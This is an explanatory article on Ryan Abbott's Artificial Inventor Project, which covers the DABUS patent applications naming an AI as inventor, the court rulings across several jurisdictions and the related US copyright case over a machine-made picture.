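# Ryan Abbott's Artificial Inventor Project and the DABUS test cases

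## What is the Artificial Inventor Project, and what does Ryan Abbott argue?

The Artificial Inventor Project is a series of pro bono test cases that seek patents and copyright for the output of AI systems when no human meets the traditional test for inventor or author. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey in England, leads the project. The AI systems belong to Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in St Louis, Missouri. Since 2018 the two have filed patent applications in 18 jurisdictions, claiming that Thaler's system DABUS, rather than a person, invented a food container and a flashing light. A related US case concerns copyright in a picture.

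Abbott is a licensed physician and a patent attorney in the United States, and a solicitor advocate (a lawyer who may argue in the higher courts) in England and Wales. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) said the project aims to promote debate about the effects of AI and to obtain guidance on whether the law protects what AI produces. He is lead counsel in the US cases and directs the foreign ones. The project's arguments come from his academic articles, which it lists on its *Resources* page. The earliest of these appeared two years before the first filing.

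### Patents, inventors and owners

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, selling or importing an invention. In exchange, the applicant publishes how the invention works, and anyone may use it once the patent expires. The invention must be new, useful and non-obvious. To judge non-obviousness, examiners and courts ask whether a hypothetical average worker in the field, the "person having ordinary skill in the art", would have found the invention obvious from what was already known.

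The inventor is whoever came up with the invention. In US law the test is conception, which means forming a definite and complete idea of the working invention in the mind. Someone who only builds what another person conceived is not an inventor. Other countries apply different tests, some of which are much easier to meet.

Inventorship is separate from ownership. An engineer who designs a new valve at work is its inventor, but the employer will usually own the patent, either because the engineer signed the rights away in advance or because the law transfers them automatically. Businesses own most patents, yet most countries require an application to name a natural person (a human being, not a company) as the inventor. In *The Artificial Inventor Project*, an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization's magazine, Abbott (2019) explained this rule as a way of giving people credit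 for inventions they do not own. The project depends on the distinction, because if the inventor need not be the owner, something that cannot own property might still be the inventor.

### DABUS and its two inventions

Thaler has a doctorate in nuclear physics and once worked for the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas, where he designed neural networks (software that learns patterns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units) to help grow diamonds with lasers. He founded Imagination Engines in 1995 to build what he calls a Creativity Machine. *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, Weber's profile for *The Economist*, describes how it works. Random noise disturbs one network, so its output drifts from the data Thaler trained it on. A second network scores the output for novelty. If the score is poor, the system adds more noise and tries again. Gillette used a Creativity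 Machine to help design the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush.

DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", applies the same idea to a very large number of networks, which Thaler puts in the millions. According to the University of Surrey's announcement of the filings, *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*, many networks generate ideas by altering the connections among themselves, while others detect the likely consequences of each idea and reinforce those that seem likely to be novel and important. Thaler uses a car as an example. One network has learned about wheels and another about axles. Both respond to roundness, so they join into a chain. With enough chains and the right amount of noise, the system could put together a new kind of car.

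Thaler says that in 2018 DABUS produced the words "food drink in fractal bottle", followed by more words about surface area and faster heat transfer. He says nobody had asked it for a product, but other people doubt that DABUS invented anything without human help.

The patent abstracts on the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page are far more specific. The first invention is a container with a fractal wall, whose shape repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each pit on the inside is a bulge on the outside. Containers can lock together by their pits and bulges, and the wall is easier to grip and transfers heat more readily. The second, "Neural Flame", is a beacon for attracting attention, for example in an emergency. Its light pulses about four times a second in an irregular pattern with a fractal dimension (a measure of how the pulses cluster and leave gaps) of about one half. The applicants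 say this pattern stands out against competing lights because it triggers the filters that people and machines use to detect anomalies.

### The filing strategy

Thaler filed two applications with the UK Intellectual Property Office in October and November 2018. The office was chosen because it can give a preliminary view on whether an invention is new, inventive and useful before it deals with formalities such as the inventor's name. The Artificial Inventor Project says that both applications passed this stage. The university was more cautious in its announcement, saying that the office had "indicated" that the inventions appeared to qualify and had not yet considered AI inventorship. A favourable preliminary view is not a granted patent, but it helped the project because a later refusal would probably have to rest on the identity of the inventor rather than the quality of the invention.

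The team named DABUS as the inventor only after this, with Thaler as applicant and owner. They announced the filings in August 2019. That year they also combined the two applications into one under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant begin seeking a patent in more than 150 countries with a single filing. They then took the combined application to 18 jurisdictions.

Thaler could have avoided the dispute by naming himself as the inventor. Abbott reports that people have claimed since at least the 1980s to hold patents on AI-generated inventions, and that some of the earliest applicants say their attorneys advised them to list themselves. Patent offices generally do not question what applicants say about inventorship. Thaler told Weber that naming himself would have been dishonest, even criminal, and that he feared a patent with the wrong inventor might be unenforceable. Misrepresenting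 inventorship can indeed bring criminal penalties in the United States and Canada.

### Can an invention have no human inventor?

Abbott's entire argument depends on the factual premise that some inventions are AI-generated and have no natural person who qualifies as the inventor. The obvious objection is that a person is always involved, whether by programming the machine, setting it the problem, or recognizing that the answer was valuable.

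In his Senate testimony, Abbott accepted that any of these people may be an inventor, depending on what they did. A developer who designs a system to solve a particular problem may well qualify. A developer who builds a general problem-solver, without knowing what problems it will be used to solve, is more like an inventor's teacher or parent. A user who only asks for a solution is like a manager who gives a colleague a problem. Recognising the value of an output can count as inventing, but only if recognising it takes some skill.

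Others object that AI is "just a tool", like a microscope. Abbott replies that people programmed the self-driving car and it goes where the passenger tells it to, yet the passenger is not driving. These replies seem to me enough to show that an invention could lack a human inventor under the US test. Whether the fractal container is such an invention depends on what happened in Thaler's office.

### Do AI-generated inventions need patents?

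Abbott also argues that refusing patents to AI-generated inventions defeats the purposes of patent law. He says the law is meant to encourage invention, make confidential information public, and encourage firms to turn inventions into products.

Abbott argues that patents make the output of inventive AI more valuable, so more people will build and use such systems. In *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors*, a doctrinal and philosophical critique of the project, Blaszczyk objects that machines need no economic incentives and are not party to the bargain between inventor and society, and that investment in new technology is growing anyway. Abbott had already conceded in 2019 that the prospect of a patent will not motivate an AI, but said it may motivate the people who develop, own and use one.

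De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, used economics to ask whether those people need more motivation than they have. They assumed a machine that produces inventions at no cost beyond computing. Building the machine still costs money, so the issue is whether anyone would build it if its inventions were free to use. A patent on the machine itself might be reward enough, and patents on all its inventions could bring in far more than was needed to get it built. The paper concluded that the incentive to invent cannot settle the matter by itself.

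Abbott answers that patents on an AI system's output have a value of their own, separate from any patent on the system itself. In *Progress on AI patent legal cases*, a commentary for his university, Abbott (2023) gave the example of drug companies. He argued that a rule against patenting AI-generated inventions would in effect bar them from automating some research tasks, even where an AI would do the work better than a person. This would be a real loss, though Abbott asserts it without measuring it. It would also be hard to measure, because, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues point out, economists lack good natural experiments comparing societies with and without patents.

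The argument from secrecy is somewhat better. Abbott says that without patents, owners of inventive AI will keep its output to themselves. De Rassenfosse and colleagues agree that secrecy obstructs trade in inventions, because buyers cannot search for unpublished ideas and may take an idea once a seller explains it. However, owners can choose secrecy for any invention, including those made by humans. Secrecy also gives no protection to products that competitors can easily take apart and copy, notably drugs, so the threat of it is weakest in the industry Abbott mentions most often.

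Drugs do support Abbott's argument about commercialisation. Most of the cost of a new medicine comes from testing it on patients, long after it is invented, and a company will hesitate to pay for trials if rivals can sell the same product the day after approval. De Rassenfosse and colleagues support this with evidence from the United States before 1980, when the federal government kept the title to inventions it had funded and would not license them exclusively. Companies had taken licences on fewer than 5 per cent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held. Where the government let companies keep the title, the figure was 25 to 30 per cent. The comparison is loose, because companies presumably kept the inventions they already wanted to sell. Still, university patenting and licensing revenue rose after Congress changed the rule in 1980.

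De Rassenfosse and colleagues weigh the three purposes together against the harm that patents do to competition and access, and find an "uneasy case" for allowing patents on AI-generated inventions. This conclusion is much weaker than Abbott's, and it leaves open whose name should be on the patents.

### Why name the machine?

A country could grant such patents without naming any inventor, or treat the AI's user as the inventor by a legal fiction. Abbott told the Senate subcommittee that either would be better than refusing the patent. He prefers to name the AI, to keep the record honest. He argues that leaving it out wrongs human inventors, because someone who has "simply asked a machine to solve a problem" would receive the same title as someone who has shown real ingenuity. The omission doesn't wrong the AI, which has no interest in credit.

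Blaszczyk also wants to protect the human inventor, but reaches the opposite conclusion. A patent is a monopoly and needs a justification, which has traditionally been that an individual contributes something new and society gains from it. Blaszczyk admits that the lone genius is largely a myth, since groups of people produce many inventions. But he thinks the myth gives the system its moral legitimacy, and he quotes the legal scholar Graham Dutfield's warning that without the human, the public would see only a business monopoly. On this view, listing DABUS as the inventor damages human inventorship more than listing a person who doesn't deserve the credit.

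Abbott's answer to part of this is that if the justification for patents depends on a human contribution, falsely naming a human does not supply one. But his argument from honesty does not show that an AI should be named as the inventor, because an applicant could disclose the AI's role without calling it that. Daryl Lim, another scholar whom Blaszczyk quotes, suggests roughly this. In Lim's view, an AI has no mind with which to conceive anything, but it may be better to identify it in the application. Abbott himself asked for a rule that applicants disclose when an AI has contributed to conception. On his account, naming the AI as inventor adds a clear line of title, so that the rewards go directly to the owner of the inventive machine.

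### Who would own the patent?

Abbott proposes that an AI's owner should own what the AI invents. Many early objections to the project assumed that its aim was for DABUS itself to own patents, which he has always denied. An AI is not a legal person and cannot hold property, and he says it should not be able to. His proposal applies the rule of accession, under which the owner of a thing owns what it produces. A farmer owns the calf because he owns the cow, and the owner of a 3D printer owns the objects it makes. The rule would only be a default. If an AI's owner, programmer and user are different parties, they could agree on another division, as long as the law gives them a clear starting point.

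Blaszczyk finds it deeply ironic to ask the law to recognise a machine as a person and then claim the products of its unpaid labour. This criticism has some force against Thaler, who believes that DABUS has feelings and told Weber that refusing to accept it as an inventor was "speciesism". It does not apply to Abbott, whose argument treats DABUS as property throughout.

A second objection is harder for Abbott to answer. Blaszczyk cites the legal scholar Johanna Gibson, who holds that accession requires some contribution to the new thing and a connection with it, not just owning the old one. He adds that patents exist only because statutes create them, so nobody can acquire one through a general principle of property. Abbott sees no reason why the owner of a machine should be less entitled to its intangible products than to its physical ones. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, and in 2023 it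 rejected the accession argument for inventions. Abbott's reply is more persuasive as advice to a legislature, and in his testimony he recommended accession as a basis for a statutory rule.

### AI legal neutrality

In that testimony, Abbott mainly asked Congress to amend the Patent Act so that a patent can never be refused because of how the invention came about. He noted that Congress had passed a similar provision in 1952 to abolish a test that reserved patents for a "flash of genius" and excluded inventions reached by patient trial and error. In his view, US courts have revived that test by rejecting inventions conceived by an AI.

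Abbott had argued for this position years earlier. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), he wrote that computers were already producing patentable inventions and that the law should treat them as inventors. The university's summary, *Computers should be named on patents as inventors for creativity to flourish* (2016), used Thaler's Creativity Machine and its toothbrush as an example, and warned that legal uncertainty would reduce innovation.

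In a second article, *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott considers what happens once inventive machines are common. Obviousness is judged from the standpoint of an imaginary skilled person, who represents the average worker in a field, and average workers increasingly use AI. AI gives them access to knowledge from outside their field and makes some tasks routine that used to require inventive skill. Abbott therefore argues that the skilled person should become a person using AI and, once inventive AI is the standard means of research in a field, an inventive AI. Because it is hard to reason about what an AI would find obvious, he suggested in his testimony that examiners might instead ask whether a standard AI could reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. If it could, the invention would get no patent, which partly addresses the worry about windfalls from inventions that any competitor's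 AI could match.

The argument's logical conclusion is that every invention would eventually be obvious. Abbott accepts this, and wrote that it would mean the "end of patents, at least as they are now". He thinks that by then society would have less need to reward invention, although drug trials would still need another incentive, such as a period of exclusive sales after approval.

Critics have doubted both the mechanism and the prediction. *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a conference response, pointed out that few patent cases depend on how skilled the hypothetical person is, so changing that person may achieve little. De Rassenfosse and colleagues add that it would be hard to distinguish the AI that found the invention from a hypothetical AI that could have found it. They also reported in 2023 that several commentators regarded the idea that AI makes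 everything obvious as science fiction. Perritt (2026) treats it as a present threat from generative AI to the viability of the patent system.

These articles apply a more general principle that Abbott (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot*, calls AI legal neutrality, which holds that the law should not discriminate between AI and people when they do the same things. The book applies it to four fields: tax, intellectual property, accidents and criminal law. In tax, Abbott argues that businesses sometimes replace people with machines to reduce their tax bills, even where the people give better service. In intellectual property, the principle leads to the DABUS cases. On criminal law, Law Gazette's review of the book reports that a robot can't be punished. Abbott concedes that treating AI and people identically in every respect would be undesirable, so neutrality is a presumption that allows exceptions.

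*Reasonable Robots*, the chapter on accidents in Abbott (2020), uses the example of self-driving cars. A human driver who injures someone is liable only for negligence, which means driving less carefully than a reasonable person would. If software does the driving, its supplier is strictly liable and must pay for harm caused by a defect, however careful it was. Abbott objects that this discourages the switch to software even where the switch would save lives. In an earlier article, *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018), he argues that a manufacturer that proves its software is safer on average than a human driver should be liable only if the car drove negligently. If Tesla predicted one death for every 200 million miles, for example, and injured plaintiffs then showed that the true figure was one for every 50 million, Tesla would be strictly liable again.

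The principle can also disadvantage people. Once software is safer than human drivers and practical to use, Abbott would judge drivers by what the software would have done, and their best efforts might no longer be a defence. He likewise proposes replacing the law's imaginary average human with a machine when judging whether an invention is obvious. The machine itself would hold no rights or debts in either field. The car's manufacturer would pay the damages, and Thaler would own the patent on the fractal container.

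## Can a machine be named as the inventor on a patent?

Thaler could not own a patent on the container until a patent office or court accepted an application that named DABUS as its inventor. The project won twice within about a week in late July 2021. South Africa's patent office granted a patent, and a judge in Australia overturned the refusal there. The Australian ruling was later reversed, which left only the South African result in place.

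### South Africa

The South African patent lists DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. The country's patent office checks only the formalities of an application, so no examiner assessed whether the container and the beacon were new or inventive.

Commentators disagree about whether South Africa's patent office considered who the inventor was. The Artificial Inventor Project points out that inventorship is one of the formalities, which would mean that the office checked the entry and accepted it. According to Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, South Africa does not examine what an international application claims about inventorship, and the press exaggerated the grant's importance. On either account, an application naming a machine as the inventor passed one country's formalities check. That is not evidence that the inventions deserve a patent, and it does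 not settle how a South African court would interpret the statute if a competitor challenged the patent.

### Australia

Since 2015, a regulation has required applicants who bring an international application to Australia to supply the inventor's name. Thaler named DABUS, and in February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents treated the application as lapsed because he thought the Patents Act 1990 could not sensibly operate with a machine as inventor. Thaler asked the Federal Court to review the decision.

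On 30 July 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia, sitting alone, ruled for Thaler in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*. The Patents Act does not define "inventor", and Beach reasoned that the word is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "computer", which can describe a person or a thing. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations. Beach asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?", and nothing in the Act expressly ruled out a machine. In his view, some inventions now arise in ways that make it unrealistic to call any human the inventor.

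Beach relied on Abbott, quoting at length from *I Think, Therefore I Invent*. In one example, a person tells an AI to design a phone battery with twice the usual life, and it returns a finished design. Abbott wrote that treating that person as the inventor for recognising the result would be unfair. It could also be impractical, he wrote, because an intern who saw the AI's report first might become the inventor instead. Beach added that the Act's stated object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation, and that refusing patents for a whole class of inventions would work against it.

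Beach then had to decide who could own the invention. Section 15 of the Act allows a patent to go only to the inventor, someone entitled to have the patent assigned to them, someone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", or the legal representative of a dead person in one of those categories. DABUS cannot own or assign anything, but Beach thought a person could derive title without a transfer. Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code, and he came into possession of the invention as soon as DABUS produced it. Beach held that this gave him title, at least on first appearance, and compared him to the owner of an animal, who also owns its young.

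The Commissioner of Patents appealed, and on 13 April 2022 five judges sitting as the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed the decision. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), the judges relied on the structure of section 15. They read its first category as referring to a natural person, from whom everyone in the other categories gets their entitlement, directly or through one other person. A thing without a legal identity cannot make an assignment. The patent statutes of 1903 and 1952 had also started from an "actual inventor", and the judges found no sign that Parliament meant to change this in 1990. Without an inventor, Thaler's rights in DABUS's output made no difference, so the judges did not rule on Beach's theory of title.

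The Full Court had the better argument. The comparison with "dishwasher" shows what "inventor" could mean in English, but section 15 uses the word in a scheme for allocating property. Beach conceded that a few other provisions seem to assume that the inventor is a person. The Full Court also suspected him of deciding what policy was desirable and then treating it as the purpose of the Act. It still said that somebody should attend to the policy question "with some urgency".

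On 11 November 2022, three judges of the High Court of Australia refused Thaler special leave (permission) to appeal. According to Mondaq's *High Court powers down DABUS patent prospects in Australia*, one of them, Justice Edelman, saw "a significant hole" in the Act, because there could now be an invention with no inventor. But the judges thought this was the wrong case for addressing it. Allens, the law firm that represented Thaler, explains in *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022) that the judges could not have explored whether he was the inventor himself. According to the patent law blog Patentology (2022), they also seemed open to the possibility that someone might be entitled to a patent on an invention with no inventor. The Full Court's ruling therefore stands, but the High Court has not endorsed it.

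### The United Kingdom

The British applications finally failed after five years. A hearing officer at the Intellectual Property Office ruled against them in December 2019, after a telephone hearing at which Abbott appeared with Thaler's patent attorney, Robert Jehan. The High Court dismissed an appeal in September 2020, and the Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal a year later, by two judges to one. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the final appeal on 20 December 2023.

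In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin wrote for the UK Supreme Court that it had only to interpret the Patents Act 1977 and apply it to Thaler's applications, on the untested assumption that DABUS had acted alone. He stressed that the court was not deciding whether technical advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable, or whether the law should expand the meaning of "inventor" to include such machines, which were policy questions.

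The first issue was what "inventor" means. Section 7 of the Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. The patent goes primarily to the inventor, but anyone who already owned the whole invention when it was made, through a rule of law or an earlier agreement, takes priority. Employers usually qualify this way. The patent may also go to the successors of any of these people, but "to no other person". In a 2007 dispute over ownership, Lord Hoffmann had called this list an exhaustive code, in which everyone other than the inventor must claim through the inventor, and had described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept.

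Lord Kitchin held that the Patents Act 1977 can only be read as requiring an inventor to be a natural person. DABUS is not a person of any kind, and Thaler did not suggest that it was. Every British judge who considered this issue decided it against him.

The second issue, which tested Abbott's accession argument, was whether Thaler could have the patents anyway, as DABUS's owner. Thaler argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced, as a farmer owns his cow's calf, without DABUS having to own it first or transfer it to him. The argument fitted the wording of section 7 quite well. If accession was a "rule of law", it could have made Thaler the owner of the inventions when DABUS made them, just as employment law makes a company the owner of what its engineers invent.

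Lord Kitchin rejected the accession argument for two reasons. First, "the invention" in section 7 means an invention that a person devised, so without a human inventor there was nothing for Thaler to own under that section. Second, accession applies when one piece of tangible property produces another, as when a cow produces a calf. DABUS had produced ideas for devices and descriptions of how to make them, and Lord Kitchin saw "no principled basis" for extending the rule to those.

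He said little about why tangibility should matter, but there is a good reason. Only one farmer can keep a calf, so the law needs to settle who owns it. Any number of people can use an idea for a bottle at once, and they are free to do so unless someone patents it. Owning the machine that produced the idea doesn't explain why everyone else should lose that freedom.

The third issue was procedural and the only one that had divided the Court of Appeal. Under section 13, an applicant has sixteen months to identify the person "whom he believes to be the inventor" and, if the inventor is someone else, to indicate how he acquired the right to the patent. Otherwise, the application counts as withdrawn. The office does not normally investigate the answers.

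Lord Justice Birss, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, agreed with his colleagues that a machine could never be an inventor, but he thought Thaler had met the requirements of section 13. As the UK Supreme Court summarised his reasoning, that section requires an applicant only to state his honest belief about what devised the invention and the basis of his claim to it. Thaler honestly believed that DABUS had devised the inventions, and he claimed them because he owned DABUS. In Birss's view, the patent office did not have to be satisfied that this claim was good, and the fact that a machine had created the inventions did not prevent it from granting Thaler the patents. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys intervened in the Supreme Court to support Birss's approach.

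Lord Kitchin agreed that section 13 sets a low bar, but said it is largely meant to protect applicants who make genuine mistakes. Thaler had made no factual mistake. He had deliberately named something that was not a person and based his right on owning it, which was insufficient in law. The office may object when a statement is defective on its face, for example if company C applied for a patent and explained only that A had assigned its rights to B.

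Birss's approach would have brought Thaler closer to a British patent than anything else in the litigation, and it has the advantage of not requiring patent clerks to decide hard legal questions. But it would mostly have postponed the problem, because the patent office had already accepted Thaler's factual claims for the purposes of the case and a later inquiry would have had nothing more to find out.

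### The United States

The American courts decided the case on the meaning of a single word and never reached the question of ownership. Thaler filed two applications with the US Patent and Trademark Office in July 2019. In the field for the inventor's surname, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He also signed the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and supplied a document that purported to assign DABUS's rights to himself. The office replied that the applications were incomplete without a valid inventor, and a federal district court in Virginia agreed.

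Abbott argued the appeal in *Thaler v. Vidal*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided on 5 August 2022. Judge Stark wrote that the court did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual", or for a joint invention the individuals, who invented or discovered the subject matter. The Act does not define "individual", but the US Supreme Court had held in 2012, in a case about a different statute, that the word means a human being unless there is some indication that Congress intended otherwise. Judge Stark found no such indication. The Act refers to an individual as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". It also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, and nothing in the record showed that an AI system could believe anything.

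Thaler pointed out that another section of the Act offers patents to "whoever invents", and that "whoever" can include companies. The court answered that the same section makes patents subject to the Act's other requirements, including the definition of an inventor. Companies can infringe patents, but that does not make them capable of inventing. In two earlier decisions, the Federal Circuit had held that corporations and sovereign states cannot be inventors.

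Thaler had a better argument under section 103. It contains the 1952 provision, which Abbott later cited to the Senate, that patentability must not depend on "the manner in which the invention was made". Refusing a patent because a machine made the invention looks very much like what those words prohibit. The court replied that section 103 is about whether an invention is obvious, and cannot override a provision that specifically addresses who may be an inventor. This reading of the statute is convincing, but it also shows why Abbott later asked Congress for an amendment.

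The court briefly rejected Thaler's remaining arguments. It said the claim that patents on AI output would encourage innovation was speculative, and that a general purpose could not override the words Congress had chosen. Thaler also argued that excluding AI raised constitutional doubts, since the Constitution provides for patents to promote progress. The court answered that this provision gives Congress a power, which Congress had used by passing the Patent Act. It was not persuaded by the South African patent, because the office there "was not interpreting our Patent Act". The court added that it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

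Thaler asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* lists supporting briefs from the Chicago Patent Attorneys, a Brooklyn legal clinic and a group of four academics. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, one of the four was the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The Court declined on 24 April 2023. This left the Federal Circuit's decision in force but was not a ruling on the merits.

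### The European Patent Office

The European Patent Office examines applications centrally for its member states under the European Patent Convention. Its Receiving Section refused the two DABUS applications in January 2020 because the inventor had to be a natural person. Thaler had also changed his explanation of how he acquired his rights, first saying that he was DABUS's employer and a few days later that he was its successor in title. The president of the office pointed out that this contradicted Thaler's own statement that machines have no rights, since a machine without rights cannot transfer any.

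In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)*, usually called J 8/20, the European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal dismissed Stephen Thaler's appeal on 21 December 2021 because a machine lacks legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights. The European Patent Convention gives the right to a patent initially to the inventor, so the inventor must be able to hold that right. Applications name the inventor mainly to protect that person's rights and to show where the applicant's right to the patent comes from, and naming a machine does neither. This reasoning differs slightly from the British and American rulings, because a company also has legal capacity. The board did not have to decide whether a company could be an inventor.

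Thaler's fallback request named no inventor and claimed a right to the patent because he had created DABUS and owned it. The board agreed that the duty to name an inventor might not apply where no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still explain where his right comes from, and the Convention recognises only the inventor and the inventor's successor in title. A successor takes over a right that somebody else had, and DABUS never had one, so owning DABUS did not make Thaler a successor.

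The board also accepted that the Convention's definition of a patentable invention is arguably not limited to what humans make. An invention could then qualify for a patent that nobody has a right to, and Justice Edelman noticed much the same problem a year later. The board left the problem to legislators and doubted that it was urgent. It knew of no unrelated application that had raised it, and no case law prevented the user or owner of a machine from naming himself as the inventor.

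J 8/20 also contains the most direct judicial answer to Abbott's argument from honesty. Thaler had told the board that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The board found no such right in the Convention, which lets human inventors ask the office not to publish their names. An applicant can describe an AI's role elsewhere in the application, though doing so would not answer Abbott's complaint about undeserved credit.

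### The 18 filings

Other countries have refused the application on similar grounds. Canada's Patent Appeal Board rejected it in 2025, reasoning that a patent is a bargain meant to encourage human ingenuity and that AI systems "do not need incentives", according to Mondaq's *Robots rejected*. The Board also rejected the accession argument. Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court of Canada, arguing that the decision fixed the meaning of "inventor" in the past. Bennett Jones, in *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*, expected a hearing in the second half of 2026. In South Korea, the Seoul High Court upheld the refusal in May 2024, according to Kangxin's *High Court Reaffirms Artificial Intelligence*. Israel's refusal is final, even though the project lists Israel among the countries that do not require applicants to disclose an inventor.

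The table shows the status of the DABUS applications on 6 March 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. The German and Swiss applications succeeded only with a human, rather than DABUS, named as the inventor. Singapore's status is uncertain because the project describes the application as pending but also lists it under final refusals.

| Jurisdiction | Result | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
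| South Africa | Patent granted | Grant in 2021, with DABUS as inventor |
| Germany | Successful appeal | Application back with the patent office after a 2024 ruling; separate utility model (a simpler form of protection) granted in 2022 |
| Switzerland | Successful appeal | Court overturned the refusal in 2025 |
| Canada | Refused, appeal pending | Appeal to the Federal Court |
| South Korea | Refused, appeal pending | Seoul High Court ruling, May 2024 |
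| China | Refused, appeal pending | Case in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court |
| New Zealand | Refused, appeal pending | Permission to appeal granted |
| Brazil | Refused, appeal pending | Appeal against the patent office's refusal |
| United States | Finally refused | Supreme Court declined the case, April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Finally refused | Supreme Court ruling, December 2023; later applications also failed |
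| European Patent Office | Finally refused | J 8/20, December 2021; later application failed in February 2026 |
| Australia | Finally refused | High Court refused leave, November 2022 |
| Japan | Finally refused | Intellectual Property High Court ruling, January 2025 |
| Israel | Finally refused | No further appeal possible |
| Taiwan | Finally refused | No further appeal possible |
| Saudi Arabia | Finally refused | Refusal after initial acceptance |
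| India | Pending | Awaiting initial examination |
| Singapore | Pending, but also listed as refused | Awaiting initial examination, by the project's summary |

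## Can a picture made by a machine be copyrighted?

The project also brought a copyright case over a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The picture shows train tracks running into a portal among what look like purple and green plants, according to California Insider's *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI*. Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register it in May 2019, listing a machine as its author. He lost at every stage, and the case ended in March 2026 when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

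Copyright is the exclusive right to copy an original work and to make new works based on it. In most countries it arises without an application, as soon as an author creates the work. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page, this is why the team at first filed only in the United States, which has a voluntary register and generally requires registration before an owner can sue for infringement. Applying for registration gave Thaler an official decision to challenge. The team has since filed an application in India, which is pending.

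Accounts differ on which of Thaler's systems made the picture. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Denies Petition on Copyright Authorship by AI* and an article on Mondaq credit DABUS. But according to Judge Millett's 2025 appeals court opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Thaler's application of 19 May 2019 listed the "Creativity Machine" as author and Thaler as owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

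### The refusals

The Copyright Office refused registration because "a human being did not create the work". It cited *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* recounts that the company that copied the photograph called photographs the product of a machine, with no human author. The Court upheld the photographer's copyright because the portrait came from his "intellectual invention". The Copyright Office takes the case to mean that a machine-made image must come from a human conception to be copyrighted.

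Thaler twice asked the office to reconsider. He agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", but argued that the human authorship requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. He also argued that opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the matter. The office's Review Board issued the final refusal in February 2022, relying on Thaler's statement that no human had contributed creatively.

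Thaler then sued, and on 18 August 2023 Judge Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the Copyright Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. She accepted that copyright can cover works made with new tools, but wrote that it "has never stretched so far" as to protect a work made "absent any guiding human hand". Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) quote both phrases in the government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*.

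### How the appeals court found a human-authorship rule

Abbott argued the appeal before three judges of the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, who unanimously upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. They had less statutory guidance than the judges in *Thaler v. Vidal*, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" but the Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author". Judge Millett therefore looked at what the rest of the Act assumes about authors.

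Millett observed that a machine has no property, lifespan, family, signature, nationality or intentions, all of which appear in the Copyright Act's rules on authorship and ownership. A copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, so the author must be able to own property. It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When the author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the power to end certain transfers of the copyright. A transfer requires the owner's signature. Unpublished works are protected whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and people become joint authors only if they intend to merge their contributions into one work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who may service and repair them.

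Millett argued that these provisions, taken together, make most sense if every author is human, but she added that none is decisive by itself. An author need not have children or a domicile, and has not always needed to be able to own property. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected the works of married American women even though the law forbade them to own the copyrights.

The example of married women weakens Millett's argument about ownership, because American law once recognised them as authors even though they could not hold the copyright. Abbott wants the law to separate authorship from ownership for AI in much the same way. Her argument about lifespan has a gap too, since the Act gives works made for employers a fixed term that does not depend on anyone's life. But Thaler needed a reading that explained all the Act's provisions, and he didn't have one. He relied on a modern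 dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". Millett replied that a court needs more than "a sympathetic dictionary definition", and that putting "machine" in place of "author" would make the Act refer to a machine's widow.

The court also relied on history. In 1966 the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". In 1973 the Office adopted a rule that works must originate with a "human agent". A commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology later compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter. Millett inferred that when Congress used the word "author" in 1976, it adopted this settled meaning.

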